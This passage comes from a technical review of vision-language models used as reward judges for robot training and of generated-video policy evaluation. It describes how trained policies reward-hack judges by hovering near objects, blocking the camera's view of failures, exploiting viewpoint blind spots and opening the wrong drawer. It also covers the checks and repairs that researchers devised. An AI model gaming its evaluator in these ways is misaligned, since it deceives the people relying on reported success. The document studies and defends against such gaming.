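| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Couldn't establish the object's state from the view | 29% | 11% | 13% |
| Treated nearness or alignment as progress | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| Reported success that the pictures contradicted | 9% | 42% | 38% |
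| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% |

The first three errors recur with every judge, and come mostly from gaps between frames, blocked views and look-alike positions. The fourth error matters most for reward hacking, because it produces confident scores of 100%. GPT-5 and Gemini sometimes mistook an object hidden behind the gripper for one the robot had lifted. In uncertain cases, SOLE-R1 usually gave a low score. This protects it from exploitation, but the robot also gets no reward for the near misses that have to come before success. The percentages are shares of each judge's failures, not error rates, and 100 episodes divided among several judges is a small sample.

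Schroeder and colleagues then retrained the judge without parts of its original method and repeated the robot training. Reward hacking increased substantially when they left out the interrupted demonstrations and trained the judge only on expert videos and partly reversed copies of them. Policies learned to hover near the object, line up with the target or block the camera's view of a failure. Removing the general training in spatial reasoning also increased hacking. Removing the written reasoning made the scores flatter and noisier, and more policies failed because they had too little to learn from.

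SOLE-R1 does less well in newer tests, and GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro are no longer the strongest general models. *D&A* (November 2026) separates describing a video from assessing it. With this method, Gemini 3 Flash outperformed SOLE-R1, and GPT-6 Astra came first on every benchmark in the comparison. In one example, SOLE-R1 and RoboReward both scored a failure as a success because it looked like one. D&A also supplied the reward for training a real robot to handle a banana and leave an ice-cream cone alone, and the robot reached 100% success in about 90 minutes.

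### A nut that never reached the peg

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. The only reward during practice came from an unmodified Qwen3-VL-8B, which judged at every step whether the task was complete. Across five training runs, the predicted reward rose, but the arm never completed the task. The judge often reported success while the arm was still picking up the nut. These policies had a better start than Schroeder's because they could also draw on a policy trained to imitate expert demonstrations.

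The judge's error rates make the outcome unsurprising. On clips from successful demonstrations, it accepted 5.3% of those in which the task was unfinished (the false positive rate) and only 0.6% of those in which it was finished (the true positive rate). If both rates stay fixed, perceived success falls as true success rises, so the policy could score higher by avoiding success, without having to discover a rare trick.

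Gumbsch and colleagues left the model as it was and rewrote its instructions, using a method they call Demo2Reward. They cut a few successful demonstrations at every step, which gives many clips of unfinished attempts and some of finished ones. A second vision-language model studies a demonstration, the judge's error rates and five of its mistakes, then proposes new wording. The new wording replaces the old if it scores higher on

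$$\text{TNR} + 0.01 \times \text{TPR}$$

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the judge rejects. Rejecting one more percentage point of unfinished clips is worth as much as accepting 100 more points of finished ones. Wording that makes the judge reject everything therefore scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. A search that reaches such wording rarely recovers, so the researchers run ten searches of 100 steps and keep the best result.

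| Task | Finished clips accepted, before → after | Unfinished clips accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Put a nut on a peg | 0.6% → 14.9% | 5.3% → 0% |
| Put a can in its container | 100% → 68.8% | 26.1% → 0% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 41.3% | 0% → 0% |
| Fit a square nut on a square peg | 33.3% → 6.7% | 1.4% → 0% |

The zeros in the last column are less impressive than they look because they come from the same three demonstrations that the search used to choose the wording. Every failure in those demonstrations is also just the early part of a successful attempt. None of the failures shows a dropped nut or a nut that only looks as if it is on the peg.

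The policies still improved. In the main experiments, the judge scored each episode once, at the end, so these runs don't exactly repeat the run in which predicted reward rose but the policy never succeeded. In Meta-World, the new wording raised success rates by up to 40% compared with the original wording under the same conditions. Policies trained to push a mug under a coffee machine did nearly as well as those trained on the environment reward, whose success rates peaked at about 60–80% across the Meta-World tasks. On a real robot learning to put a lid on a pot, success after about 100 episodes was 20% higher than with the original wording and the same as with a hand-written check.

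In the most informative case, the square nut, the new wording made the judge miss far more real successes, yet the policy learned better. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that false positives do more harm than false negatives, at least when the policy also has demonstrations to learn from.

Some of the new instructions are strange. One calls a blue stick red, and another accepts a closed box only if the robot has also lifted it off the table. Policies trained with alternative wordings reached similar success rates. But the instructions suit how the model interprets a few particular recordings, and Gumbsch and colleagues warn that the wording could stop working if the lighting or camera changes between the demonstrations and training.

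### Moving the camera

The grasping hand of 2017 fooled raters who saw it from a single viewpoint. In a 2025 course project at Stanford University, three students ran a similar experiment with a model as the judge. A simulated arm had to move its gripper to a red target, and Gemma-3 27B scored how close the two looked. Before training, the scores had a correlation of 0.6 with actual closeness when the gripper and target were side by side from the camera's viewpoint, but −0.2 when one was behind the other.

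The trained policy exploited this weakness. More than 80% of its final positions lay in a narrow corridor along the camera's line of sight, where the gripper seemed to touch the target, but the gripper came within the required distance of the target in only 7% of attempts.

The students then showed the judge half of the training environments from the front and the other half from the side. When the gripper covers the target in one view, the other view shows the gap between them, so the same position didn't earn a high score from both. The corridor disappeared and success rose to 41% of attempts, with 95% ending fairly close to the target. The students warn that the fix is specific to this environment and probably won't work in many other cases. They tested one task, and each run took more than 30 hours, which limited how many they could do.

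### What each repair changes

The four repairs intervene at different points, so they help with different errors:

| What changes | Example | What it requires | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Schroeder and colleagues | Many realistic failures, and over a week on eight GPUs | Events that the camera missed |
| Instructions | Gumbsch and colleagues | 3–10 labelled demonstrations | Failures unlike an unfinished success |
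| Threshold | Huang and colleagues | A set of known matches | Failures that score higher than real successes |
| Viewpoint | Stanford students | Another camera position | Misreadings of a clear picture |

New instructions or training data can change the order in which the judge ranks two episodes, because they change how it interprets the same pictures, but a threshold can't. Only another viewpoint adds evidence, and it helps only if the judge can use it. When Schroeder and colleagues gave GPT-5 and Gemini the wrist camera's view as well as the external one, policies did worse on ten simple tasks. On the real robot, the models sometimes described the combined image as containing several robots. The Stanford students avoided this problem by showing one view at a time.

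Specialised judges are more reliable than unmodified models, but they don't always produce better results. *Large Reward Models* (2026) used judges' progress scores to weight the examples that real robots imitated, which is an easier test than learning from random movements. An unmodified Qwen3-VL raised success rates on two of the four tasks and lowered them on the other two. Success at pulling a tissue from a box rose from 8% to 95%, but success at opening a drawer fell from 47% to 18%. The specialised judge raised success rates on all four tasks, reaching 88% on the tissue task and 62% on the drawer task.

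In Gumbsch and colleagues' tests, a judge given better instructions outperformed RoboReward, a judge with specialised training that starts from the same Qwen3-VL-8B model. Policies trained on RoboReward's grades did not succeed consistently on the two tasks where the team tried the grades raw, rescaled and converted to pass or fail. The comparison favours the new instructions because they were derived from demonstrations of the same tasks, while RoboReward was trained mostly on data from real robots and had to judge a simulation.

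The kind of failure in a judge's training data also matters. According to *Dream2Reward* (2026), ReWiND makes failures by rewinding recordings, and another judge, VLAC, learns from mismatched examples. SOLE-R1's ablation suggests that such artificial failures are a weak substitute for real failed attempts, although it tested only reversed video.

In all four cases the judge's weights stay fixed while the policy trains. The only part of the judge that changes is BiMI's frequency term. If an agent learns to trigger the same instruction constantly, this term reduces the reward for that instruction in the next round, whether the agent has found a look-alike or is drinking because it is thirsty.

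## When true success and a hidden failure rise together

A policy can learn to act on the wrong object even while perceived and true success both rise, which would normally suggest that it is learning the task. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe such runs in *CRITICHACK*. They told a robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet and trained it on Robometer's score. The arm opened the middle drawer more often, but it also became more likely to open the upper drawer instead.

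### The wrong drawer

A diffusion policy controlled the arm, producing each short burst of movement by refining random noise in steps. It had learned from demonstrations and already opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of episodes. Each training run then consisted of 40 rounds of 126 episodes. At the end of each episode, Robometer processed eight frames, and the only reward was its estimated probability of success at the last frame.

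The simulator's record of the drawers, which Robometer never saw, sorted every episode into one of three outcomes:

- A success leaves the middle drawer at least 54 mm open.
- A *wrong-object failure* misses that target and pulls the upper drawer, which starts partly open, more than 20 mm further out.
- Any other episode counts as an "other failure".

For comparison, Luo and colleagues trained the same policy on the simulator's own measure of completion, the opening of the middle drawer as a fraction of 54 mm. They tested every final policy on the same 512 starting conditions. Wrong-object failures made up 14.1% of episodes before training. The changes are in percentage points:

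| Reward used in training | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B's grade | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Completion, from the simulator | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Both outcomes rose in all five Robometer runs. The 1.6-point rise under the completion reward could be due to chance. Three more runs with each of these two rewards, on a second machine, showed the same pattern. Across all sixteen runs, wrong-object failures rose 8.3 points more under Robometer than under the completion reward (95% interval about 5 to 12).

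The published recipe adds up Robometer's progress scores and treats the episode as finished once the success probability passes 0.6. On a separate set of drawer episodes, the probability passed that threshold in 73% of successes and 89% of wrong-object failures.

Robometer's developers, Liang and colleagues, already knew of this kind of error in its rival, RoboReward. They report that RoboReward often gave top marks to a robot that had picked up the wrong object, which reinforced the mistake during training. In an example from *TrustRoboReward* (2026), a robot told to put an onion in a pot put an egg there instead, and the two sizes of RoboReward graded the episode 4 and 5 out of 5 when the correct grade was 1. The drawer runs show that Robometer makes the same kind of mistake.

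Luo and colleagues also trained a second starting policy, which had already had some training on learned rewards. Robometer raised its success rate by 8.4 points and its wrong-object failure rate by 3.8. They compared each starting condition before and after training, across five runs. The policy mostly replaced fumbled attempts with opened drawers, some of which were the wrong drawer. Of the episodes that had ended in other failures, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures.

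The effect carried over to a physical robot. Luo and colleagues copied policies from simulation to a Franka arm without further training and ran 120 trials for each row, with three training runs behind each trained policy:

| Policy on the physical robot | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

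The two trained policies differ by 14.2 points in wrong-object failures. The interval is wide, roughly 4 to 25 points, but excludes zero. The gain in success under Robometer could be chance, so these trials are stronger evidence of the failure than of the improvement.

### Why a good accuracy figure hides it

The *AUROC* is a common measure of a judge that gives scores. It is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the acceptance threshold moves. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) contains a short proof that the area and the probability are equal.

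On the starting policy's 512 episodes, Robometer's AUROC was .850, which looks good. Between successes and wrong-object failures alone, it was .539, barely better than guessing. As Luo and colleagues point out, the overall figure is an exact weighted average of the AUROCs against each kind of failure. If wrong-object failures make up a fraction w of all failures, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{all failures}} = w \times \text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong-object}} + (1 - w) \times \text{AUROC}_{\text{other}}$$

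There were 72 wrong-object failures and 352 others, so w is 0.17. Robometer's AUROC was .539 against the wrong-object failures and .914 against the others, which gives an overall AUROC of 0.17 × .539 + 0.83 × .914 = .850. If Robometer had ranked every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been .76. With the second starting policy, it ranked wrong-object failures above successes more often than not. Over all the episodes from that part of the study, its AUROC was .372 against wrong-object failures and .813 against all failures.

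To find out what Robometer's scores depended on, Luo and colleagues rescored 3,584 recorded episodes with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", every kind of episode scored close to zero. With "open the top drawer", episodes in which the arm had opened the middle drawer, as originally instructed, averaged .75. Episodes in which it had opened the top drawer by mistake averaged only .60, even though that drawer was now the right one. Robometer's scores reflected whether the instruction was to open a drawer, but not which drawer it meant. RoboReward-8B also scored the middle-drawer episodes higher, but by a smaller margin.

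Robometer's training includes videos paired with the wrong instruction, but those instructions come from other tasks in a huge collection. The model can usually reject a mismatch because the whole activity is different. To learn to tell two drawers in one cabinet apart, it needs examples of the same action on a neighbouring object, and Luo and colleagues recommend adding them.

Some judges handle such cases worse than Robometer does. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on 1,117 videos of real robots. They separately examined failures in which the robot broke part of the instruction, for instance by using the wrong object or destination, or went through the right motions without the right effect. Robometer, GPT-6.1 Sol and a judge called Flora-Rewarder each scored few of these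 failures as high as the median completed episode. Three other judges scored half or more of them that high. The general-purpose models also detected a dropped object much more reliably than one placed in the wrong spot, which looks like progress unless the viewer checks the instruction.

The median completed episode is a high bar, though. A failure can score well below it and still become more common in training.

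### What training makes more common

Suppose training maximises the average reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀. For any policy π, the objective can be rearranged:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta), \qquad \pi_\beta(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

Here τ is an episode, r(τ) its reward, β the strength of the penalty, and Z the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. β ln Z is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies match, so the best policy is π_β. It can produce every episode the starting policy could, with each episode's probability multiplied by e^{r/β} and rescaled. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) compares this to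 updating a belief, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

The share of episodes with outcome c changes from p₀(c) to

$$p_\beta(c) = p_0(c)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta} \mid c]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}]} \;\approx\; p_0(c)\left(1 + \frac{\bar r_c - \bar r}{\beta}\right)$$

The approximation holds when β is large, which means optimisation is weak. Here r̄_c is the starting policy's mean reward on episodes with outcome c, and r̄ is its mean reward over all episodes. An outcome therefore becomes more common if its mean reward exceeds r̄, even if successes score higher.

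These are the drawer figures, with β = 2 chosen for illustration:

| Outcome | Share before | Mean Robometer score | Difference from average (.32) | Share at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | .64 | +.32 | 19.9% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | .61 | +.29 | 16.1% |
| Other failure | 68.8% | .18 | −.14 | 64.0% |

Robometer does score successes highest, by .03. But most of the starting policy's episodes are failures that get nowhere and score low, and compared with those, opening the wrong drawer scores nearly as high as opening the right one. Training therefore makes both more likely and the failures that get nowhere less likely, as the physical robot and the before-and-after comparison showed.

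The formula describes an ideal optimiser, but Luo and colleagues' drawer training limited the size of each update instead of penalising the total distance from the starting policy. It could also produce movements that the starting policy never made. When they reweighted the starting episodes until Robometer's average score rose as much as it had in training, the formula gave rises of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures. The measured rises over all eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points. For the second starting policy, the formula gave about half of the measured rise in success. The formula is therefore a better guide to the direction of a change than to its size.

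Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, found the same condition in chatbots that agree with a user's false belief. They scored agreeing and correcting answers with public reward models, and the agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When they generated new answers and picked the highest-scoring one, choosing from more answers made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

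### When success starts to fall

If every success scored exactly .64, every wrong-object failure .61 and every other failure .18, stronger optimisation would eventually favour the right drawer. By the formula, wrong-object failures would first rise to about 37% of episodes, and successes would begin to displace them only after the other failures were nearly gone.

Real scores vary within each outcome, and as β shrinks, e^{r/β} gives more and more of the weight to the very highest. Suppose instead that half of the wrong-object failures score .90 and the other half .30. Their mean is .60, still below the successes' .64. With rounded starting shares, the formula gives:

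| Optimisation strength (1/β) | Success | Wrong-object failure | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| 1 | 23% | 19% | 58% |
| 5 | 33% | 53% | 14% |
| 10 | 15% | 84% | 1% |
| 20 | 1% | 99% | 0% |

Success and the hidden failure rise together at first. Later the failure dominates and success collapses, as in the curves that Gao and colleagues measured for text. A tester who stopped at the third row would report that success had nearly doubled.

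Luo and colleagues reached the later stage with a simpler training method. They froze the policy and trained only a selector that chose which of 24 fixed noise patterns the policy started from. In two runs with the GRPO algorithm, the selector settled on the patterns that Robometer scored highest. Out of 64 test episodes, successes fell from 12 to 4 in one run and from 10 to 4 in the other, while wrong-object failures (those involving the wrong drawer) rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53. Selectors trained on completion reached 54 and 58 successes, so some of the 24 patterns worked well. Of the 16 episodes that Robometer scored highest from the second starting policy and its trained versions, 13 were wrong-object failures.

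### Predictions on a second task

Luo and colleagues came up with their explanation for the first drawer runs after training had finished, so they tested it on a new task with predictions fixed in advance. The robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby that was either blue or almost the same red. Stacking the decoy counted as a wrong-object failure.

The starting policy chose a cube mainly by where it stood. In one scene with the near-red decoy, 74% of its stacks used the cube in the first position, and after the two cubes swapped places the figure was 78%. A stacked decoy therefore tends to take the place of a stacked target, so the relevant comparison is between those two outcomes and not with the average episode. Robometer happened to give higher scores to stacks made from the second position. These are its mean scores before training and the share of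 episodes that ended with the decoy on the block:

| Target's position | Decoy | Score, target stacked | Score, decoy stacked | Prediction | Decoy stacked, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Near-red | .55 | .67 | Rise | 20% → 69% |
| Second | Near-red | .73 | .52 | No rise | 18% → 0% |
| First | Near-red or blue | .67 | .45 | No rise | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions held, with three Robometer runs per setting. In the two settings without a predicted rise, true success reached 88% and 84%. Policies trained on the simulator's record of success stopped stacking the decoy in the first setting as well, so the task didn't make the mistake unavoidable.

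The result in the last row was the hardest to predict. When the decoy is always near-red, Robometer gives higher scores for the decoy's position than for the target's. But it gives low scores to a stacked blue cube, and the policy chooses mostly the same position for both colours. Averaged over the two colours, the target's position scores higher, and the policy stopped stacking the near-red decoy too.

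These results also show how much the rule's predictions depend on choosing the right comparison. The average episode scored between .30 and .34 in all three settings, well below the score of a stacked decoy, so the drawer version of the rule would have predicted a rise every time and been wrong twice. Luo and colleagues got it right because they had studied how the starting policy picks a cube.

### A check before training

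The rule needs only the starting policy's episodes, so it can serve as a test of a judge before anyone trains on it:

1. Run the starting policy once on the test conditions.
2. Label each episode as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every episode with the judge.
4. Flag the judge if wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the episodes they compete with. On the drawer task those are all episodes, and in stacking they are the episodes with the target on the block.

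Luo and colleagues applied the check to nine combinations of starting policy, task and reward, and it was right in all nine. They made seven of these predictions before training. This is a good record, but the cases overlap heavily because they cover only two simulated tasks and every reward comes from Robometer or RoboReward.

The check predicts whether a failure will spread, but not by how much. RoboReward-8B scored wrong-object failures only .16 above its average, yet those failures rose by 11.6 points. For the second starting policy, Robometer's gap was .36, but the rise was only 3.8 points. The judges use their scales differently, and the starting policies differ in how easily they can learn to open the upper drawer.

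In a simulator, a program can read the labels from the state. For a physical robot, a person has to watch the videos, but 120 to 512 episodes are far fewer than the 5,040 in a single training run. In the untrained policy's 120 physical trials, Robometer gave wrong-object failures a mean score of .59, compared with .10 overall. The check would therefore have flagged the problem there too, although the .59 is based on only ten failures.

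More seriously, the check covers only failures that someone has thought to define. If Luo and colleagues hadn't recorded the upper drawer, they would have counted its openings among the other failures, and the Robometer runs would have looked like ordinary progress. The rule suggests watching the failures that the judge scores above average, but the starting episodes may not include a rare one, such as the look-alike cup in the earlier toy calculation. The upper drawer was easier to find because about one in seven starting episodes already ended with it open.

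### Putting the other objects back

Stopping training early would have reduced wrong-object failures, but also success. When Luo and colleagues tested the second starting policy after every ten rounds, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.8 points, and success by 1.1, 3.1, 6.2 and 8.4. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for the real instruction made the problem worse, because Robometer gives the middle drawer a higher score under either instruction. Multiplying Robometer's score by a small classifier's score raised success by 15.5 points with no rise in wrong-object failures, but the classifier needed training on 384 drawer episodes with outcome labels.

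Their other repair needs no labels. After each episode, the simulator restores its state at each of the eight frames, moves every object that the instruction doesn't name back to its starting position, and renders the frame again. Robometer then scores the new frames with the original instruction. If the arm has opened the upper drawer by mistake, the new frames show that drawer in its starting position, so the arm appears to have accomplished nothing. The mean score of the starting policy's wrong-object failures fell from .61 to .19, below the new average of .27, while the mean for successes stayed at .61.

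The check therefore predicted no rise, and training confirmed it. Over three drawer runs, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, nearly the same changes as with the completion reward. In the stacking setting where Robometer had promoted the decoy, the new policies never stacked the decoy, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, the repaired policies succeeded about as often as the original Robometer policies but opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, down from 24.2%.

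Redrawing the pictures without moving anything back did not solve the problem, so the fix depends on the reset. Luo and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that gave no reward whenever an unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm. Of the starting policy's 88 successes, 85 had moved another drawer by more than that, and training on the rule cut successes to 25.

The repair depends on a simulator that can restore and redraw every moment of an episode. Policies trained in simulation can move to a real robot, as these did, but a robot that trains in a real kitchen can't use the repair. A simulator that records object positions could often compute the environment reward too, and on the drawer task that reward worked equally well. The repair is most useful when a simulator has many tasks and nobody has written a success check for each, because it needs only a list of the objects that each instruction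 names.

By design, it also removes evidence. If a robot knocks over a glass while putting away the red cup, and the instruction mentions only the cup and the cupboard, every picture the judge sees will show the glass upright again.

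## Judging agents inside generated video

The repair in the drawer experiments needed a simulator that could move objects back and redraw the scene. A *world model* can draw a scene without any record of where its objects are. Most world models are video generators fine-tuned on recordings of robots. The model takes a camera image and the robot's actions, and predicts the video those actions would produce. A person or a VLM then judges that video as if it were a real recording. No robot has to move, so nobody has to put the cup back on the worktop between attempts.

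In a *closed-loop* test, the policy receives the first image and chooses a short burst of movement. The world model generates the next stretch of video, the policy receives the newest frame as its next camera image, and the cycle repeats until time runs out. In a *replay*, the world model gets a complete list of actions the policy has already chosen. Closed-loop tests are harder because the policy acts on errors in the video. If the video wrongly shows the cup in the gripper, the policy will carry on to the cupboard as though it were holding the cup.

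### Two sources of error

The video may show something that wouldn't happen, or the judge may misread what it shows. Suppose the world model shows a share a of real failures as successes and a share b of real successes as failures. The judge accepts a share m of the videos that show a success and a share f of those that show a failure. If the judge's errors depend only on what the video shows, the error rates for the two together are

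$$\text{FPR} = am + (1-a)f, \qquad \text{TPR} = (1-b)m + bf$$

Take a robot that would really shelve the cup in 20% of attempts, and an optimistic world model with a = 30% and b = 10%. The reported success rate then depends on the judge:

| Judge | Shown successes accepted (m) | Shown failures accepted (f) | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 100% | 0% | 42% |
| Lenient | 100% | 20% | 54% |
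| Strict | 50% | 0% | 21% |

The lenient judge's errors add to those of the world model, while the strict judge's errors cancel them almost exactly in the overall success rate. Out of 1,000 attempts, the strict judge accepts 90 that would really succeed and 120 that would fail. The reported rate is nearly right, but more than half of the accepted videos would be bad examples for another robot to imitate.

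People can measure the judge's errors by checking its scores against the generated videos. Tests on real recordings don't establish its accuracy on generated video, where objects such as cups can melt or vanish. Measuring the world model's errors requires comparing the generated video with a real attempt from the same starting point.

### How closely the results match real trials

*WorldEval* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared four policies on a real two-armed robot and in generated video, with 40 attempts per task and over 1,000 real trials in all. Gemini 2.0 labelled each generated video a success or a failure. On three tasks, the correlations between real and predicted success rates were 0.958, 0.887 and 0.980, an average of 0.942. With a conventional simulator of the same robot, the correlation averaged 0.411.

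Some of this agreement may arise for the wrong reason. The world model receives the policy's internal code for the robot's movements, not the movements themselves, and it learned these codes from fully trained policies. Li and colleagues found that codes from half-trained policies made the video worse, and that deformed objects and ghostly arms were most common with weak policies. A judge will usually fail a broken video, and because a weak policy usually fails in reality too, the ranking can be right even when the video doesn't show what the robot would have done.

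*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reported predicted success rates very close to the real ones. The study used six public policies, with the same 90 real sessions for each, or 540 attempts in total. Its world model, HF-WM, generated a video of each attempt from the first image and the policy's actions. GPT-5 judged the generated videos, and people had labelled the real attempts. The predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983 and differed by 2.41 percentage points on average, or about two sessions in 90. The predicted ranking matched the real one, except that it tied two policies whose real totals differed by one success.

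This result is less useful than it sounds because the test replayed actions that policies had chosen in response to real camera images. The real robot had already done the work that a world model is supposed to save. The actions may also hint at the outcome, because a robot that misses a cup often goes back for it. The 2.41-point figure is a difference between totals, so a session wrongly passed offsets one wrongly failed.

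Tu and colleagues found that a written instruction could pull the video towards what the words described and away from what the actions would cause. To remove this shortcut, they gave the model the same neutral sentence with every robot video. The world model in *WorldEval*, by contrast, received the real instruction.

*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest closed-loop comparison of this kind, with eight policies and 4,186 generated episodes. The starting images came from RoboArena, a benchmark that tests policies on real robots in many places. GPT-4o graded each episode from 0 to 5, and the average grades correlated at 0.989 with the RoboArena leaderboard. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the correlation was 0.944. The whole comparison took about 100 hours on one H100 graphics processor.

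The four studies that compared policies rest on different judges:

| Study | Policies | Judge of the generated video | Correlation with real results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 4 | Gemini 2.0 | 0.942, average of three tasks |
| Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BridgeV2W* | 3 | People | 0.84 |
| Jeon and colleagues | 8 | GPT-4o | 0.989 |
| Tu and colleagues | 6 | GPT-5 | 0.983 |

### What a high correlation leaves open

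A correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise together along a straight line. It ignores a constant gap between them, and it ignores the slope of the line. Suppose a world model turns 40% of every policy's failures into successes and makes no other mistakes, and the judge is perfect. A policy with a true success rate t then gets a predicted rate of t + 0.4(1 − t):

| Policy | Real success | Predicted success |
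|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 46% |
| B | 20% | 52% |
| C | 30% | 58% |
| D | 40% | 64% |
| E | 50% | 70% |
| F | 60% | 76% |

The correlation is exactly 1, although the predictions are 26 points too high on average. The weakest policy is overestimated the most because it has the most failures that can be mispredicted as successes. These predictions would be fine for choosing the best of the six policies but dangerous for deciding whether any is good enough to use, since policy B appears to succeed more often than not.

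HF-WM doesn't have this problem on the sessions tested, because its predicted rates were close to the real ones. The correlation in *RoboWorld* can't rule out the problem, because it compares grades from 0 to 5 with leaderboard scores on a different scale.

Six policies are enough to show that the agreement isn't luck. If they were a random sample of policies, the usual 95% interval around the correlation of 0.983 would run from about 0.85 to 0.998. Adding sessions makes each policy's success rate more precise but doesn't narrow this interval much, because there are still only six policies. With four policies, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level, and with three it has to exceed 0.997. Chen and colleagues report single-task correlations of 0.655 to 0.982, each from three policies, so none is significant on its own.

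Results from six policies are also weak evidence about a seventh that fails in a new way. As in *AutoEval*, a wide spread between good and bad policies makes a high correlation easier to reach, so a high correlation doesn't show that the world model could distinguish two versions of one policy that differ by a few points.

In a further experiment, Jeon and colleagues edited the starting images to look like spacecraft cabins, mine tunnels and other places where testing is difficult. The correlation with the ordinary RoboArena leaderboard was still 0.970. This shows that the policies kept roughly the same order when the background changed. It does not show that the video correctly predicted what would happen in those places, because nobody ran the robots there.

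### Videos that repair the robot's mistakes

Chen and colleagues found that their world model, BridgeV2W, tended to predict more success than the real robot achieved. People judged these videos, so a lenient VLM can't explain the difference. To look for the cause, the researchers shifted a correct sequence of grasping actions 2 centimetres to one side. The generated video still showed a successful grasp, although an error of that size makes the real robot fail.

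The model had trained mainly on successful demonstrations, where an object nearly always rises with the gripper after the gripper closes near it. A model that has learned this pattern will show the object rising even when the gripper has missed it.

Other world models have the same weakness. Tu and colleagues tested six earlier ones on 100 recordings from a public robot dataset and 100 failed real runs, and nearly every measure of video quality was worse on the failures. They also used a separate model to infer the robot's actions from the generated video, then compared these with the actions supplied. The error rose from 0.445 on successful runs to 0.712 on failed ones for OSCAR, one of the strongest earlier models, but only from 0.328 to 0.336 for HF-WM. These errors depend on the separate model's inferences, but ordinary measures of image similarity show the same pattern.

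The judge in *RoboWorld*, GPT-4o, inflated scores, as an optimistic world model does. On about 100 generated episodes, its grades averaged about one point higher than people's. It sometimes gave a 4 or 5 to an episode in which the scene had hardly changed, describing a completed task that the video didn't show. The scoring procedure probably adds to the inflation, because GPT-4o grades the two halves of an episode separately and the higher grade counts, so one mistakenly high grade is enough to raise the score. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current judge might do better.

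Jeon and colleagues also designed the grades to avoid penalizing a policy for the world model's faults. Objects in the generated video tended to fall apart or change shape once the robot touched them. If this happens while the robot is handling the right object, the episode can still earn a 4, the same as a near success. If it happens at first contact, the grade is 3. The judge looks for such faults in the wrist camera's view and uses only the two fixed cameras to decide whether the task succeeded.

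These rules improved the ranking. The rank correlation with the leaderboard was 0.970, compared with 0.922 for a plain success rate and 0.862 when the judge also used the wrist view to assess success. But a score of 4 can mean either that the robot almost shelved the cup or that the cup dissolved in its fingers. In the second case, nobody knows what the real robot would have done, so the grade is a reasonable guess about the policy's ability rather than a measurement of success.

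### Which kinds of video quality matter

*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied what makes a world model useful for testing policies. The researchers took 324,000 short segments generated by world models that more than 100 teams had entered in a public challenge, and joined them into full episodes of 20 to 30 segments each. Three people compared each episode with the real one and scored it from 0 to 3. An episode with the right outcome got 3 if the video was also faithful and 2 if it wasn't. One with the wrong outcome got 1 or 0 on the same basis.

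They then calculated how well various automatic measures tracked the human scores across the entries:

| Automatic measure | What it assesses | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Subject consistency | Whether objects keep their appearance | 0.88 |
| Perspectivity | A VLM's rating of depth, lighting and overlap | 0.86 |
| Instruction following | A VLM's rating of the action, object and task state | 0.84 |
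| Semantic alignment | Similarity between written descriptions of the real and generated videos | 0.11 |
| Interaction quality | A VLM's rating of contact, force and friction | −0.11 |
| Photometric consistency | Stability of surface textures | −0.42 |
| Background consistency | Stability of the background | −0.45 |

The last two measures favoured worse world models. Ma and colleagues explain that a video in which nothing moves has a perfectly stable background, although it ignores the robot's actions. This can't fully explain the result, because both measures already penalised too little movement, though the penalty may have been too weak. The poor result for interaction quality suggests that VLMs of the time couldn't rate physical realism well enough to rank world models, even though their ratings of perspective and task state were useful.

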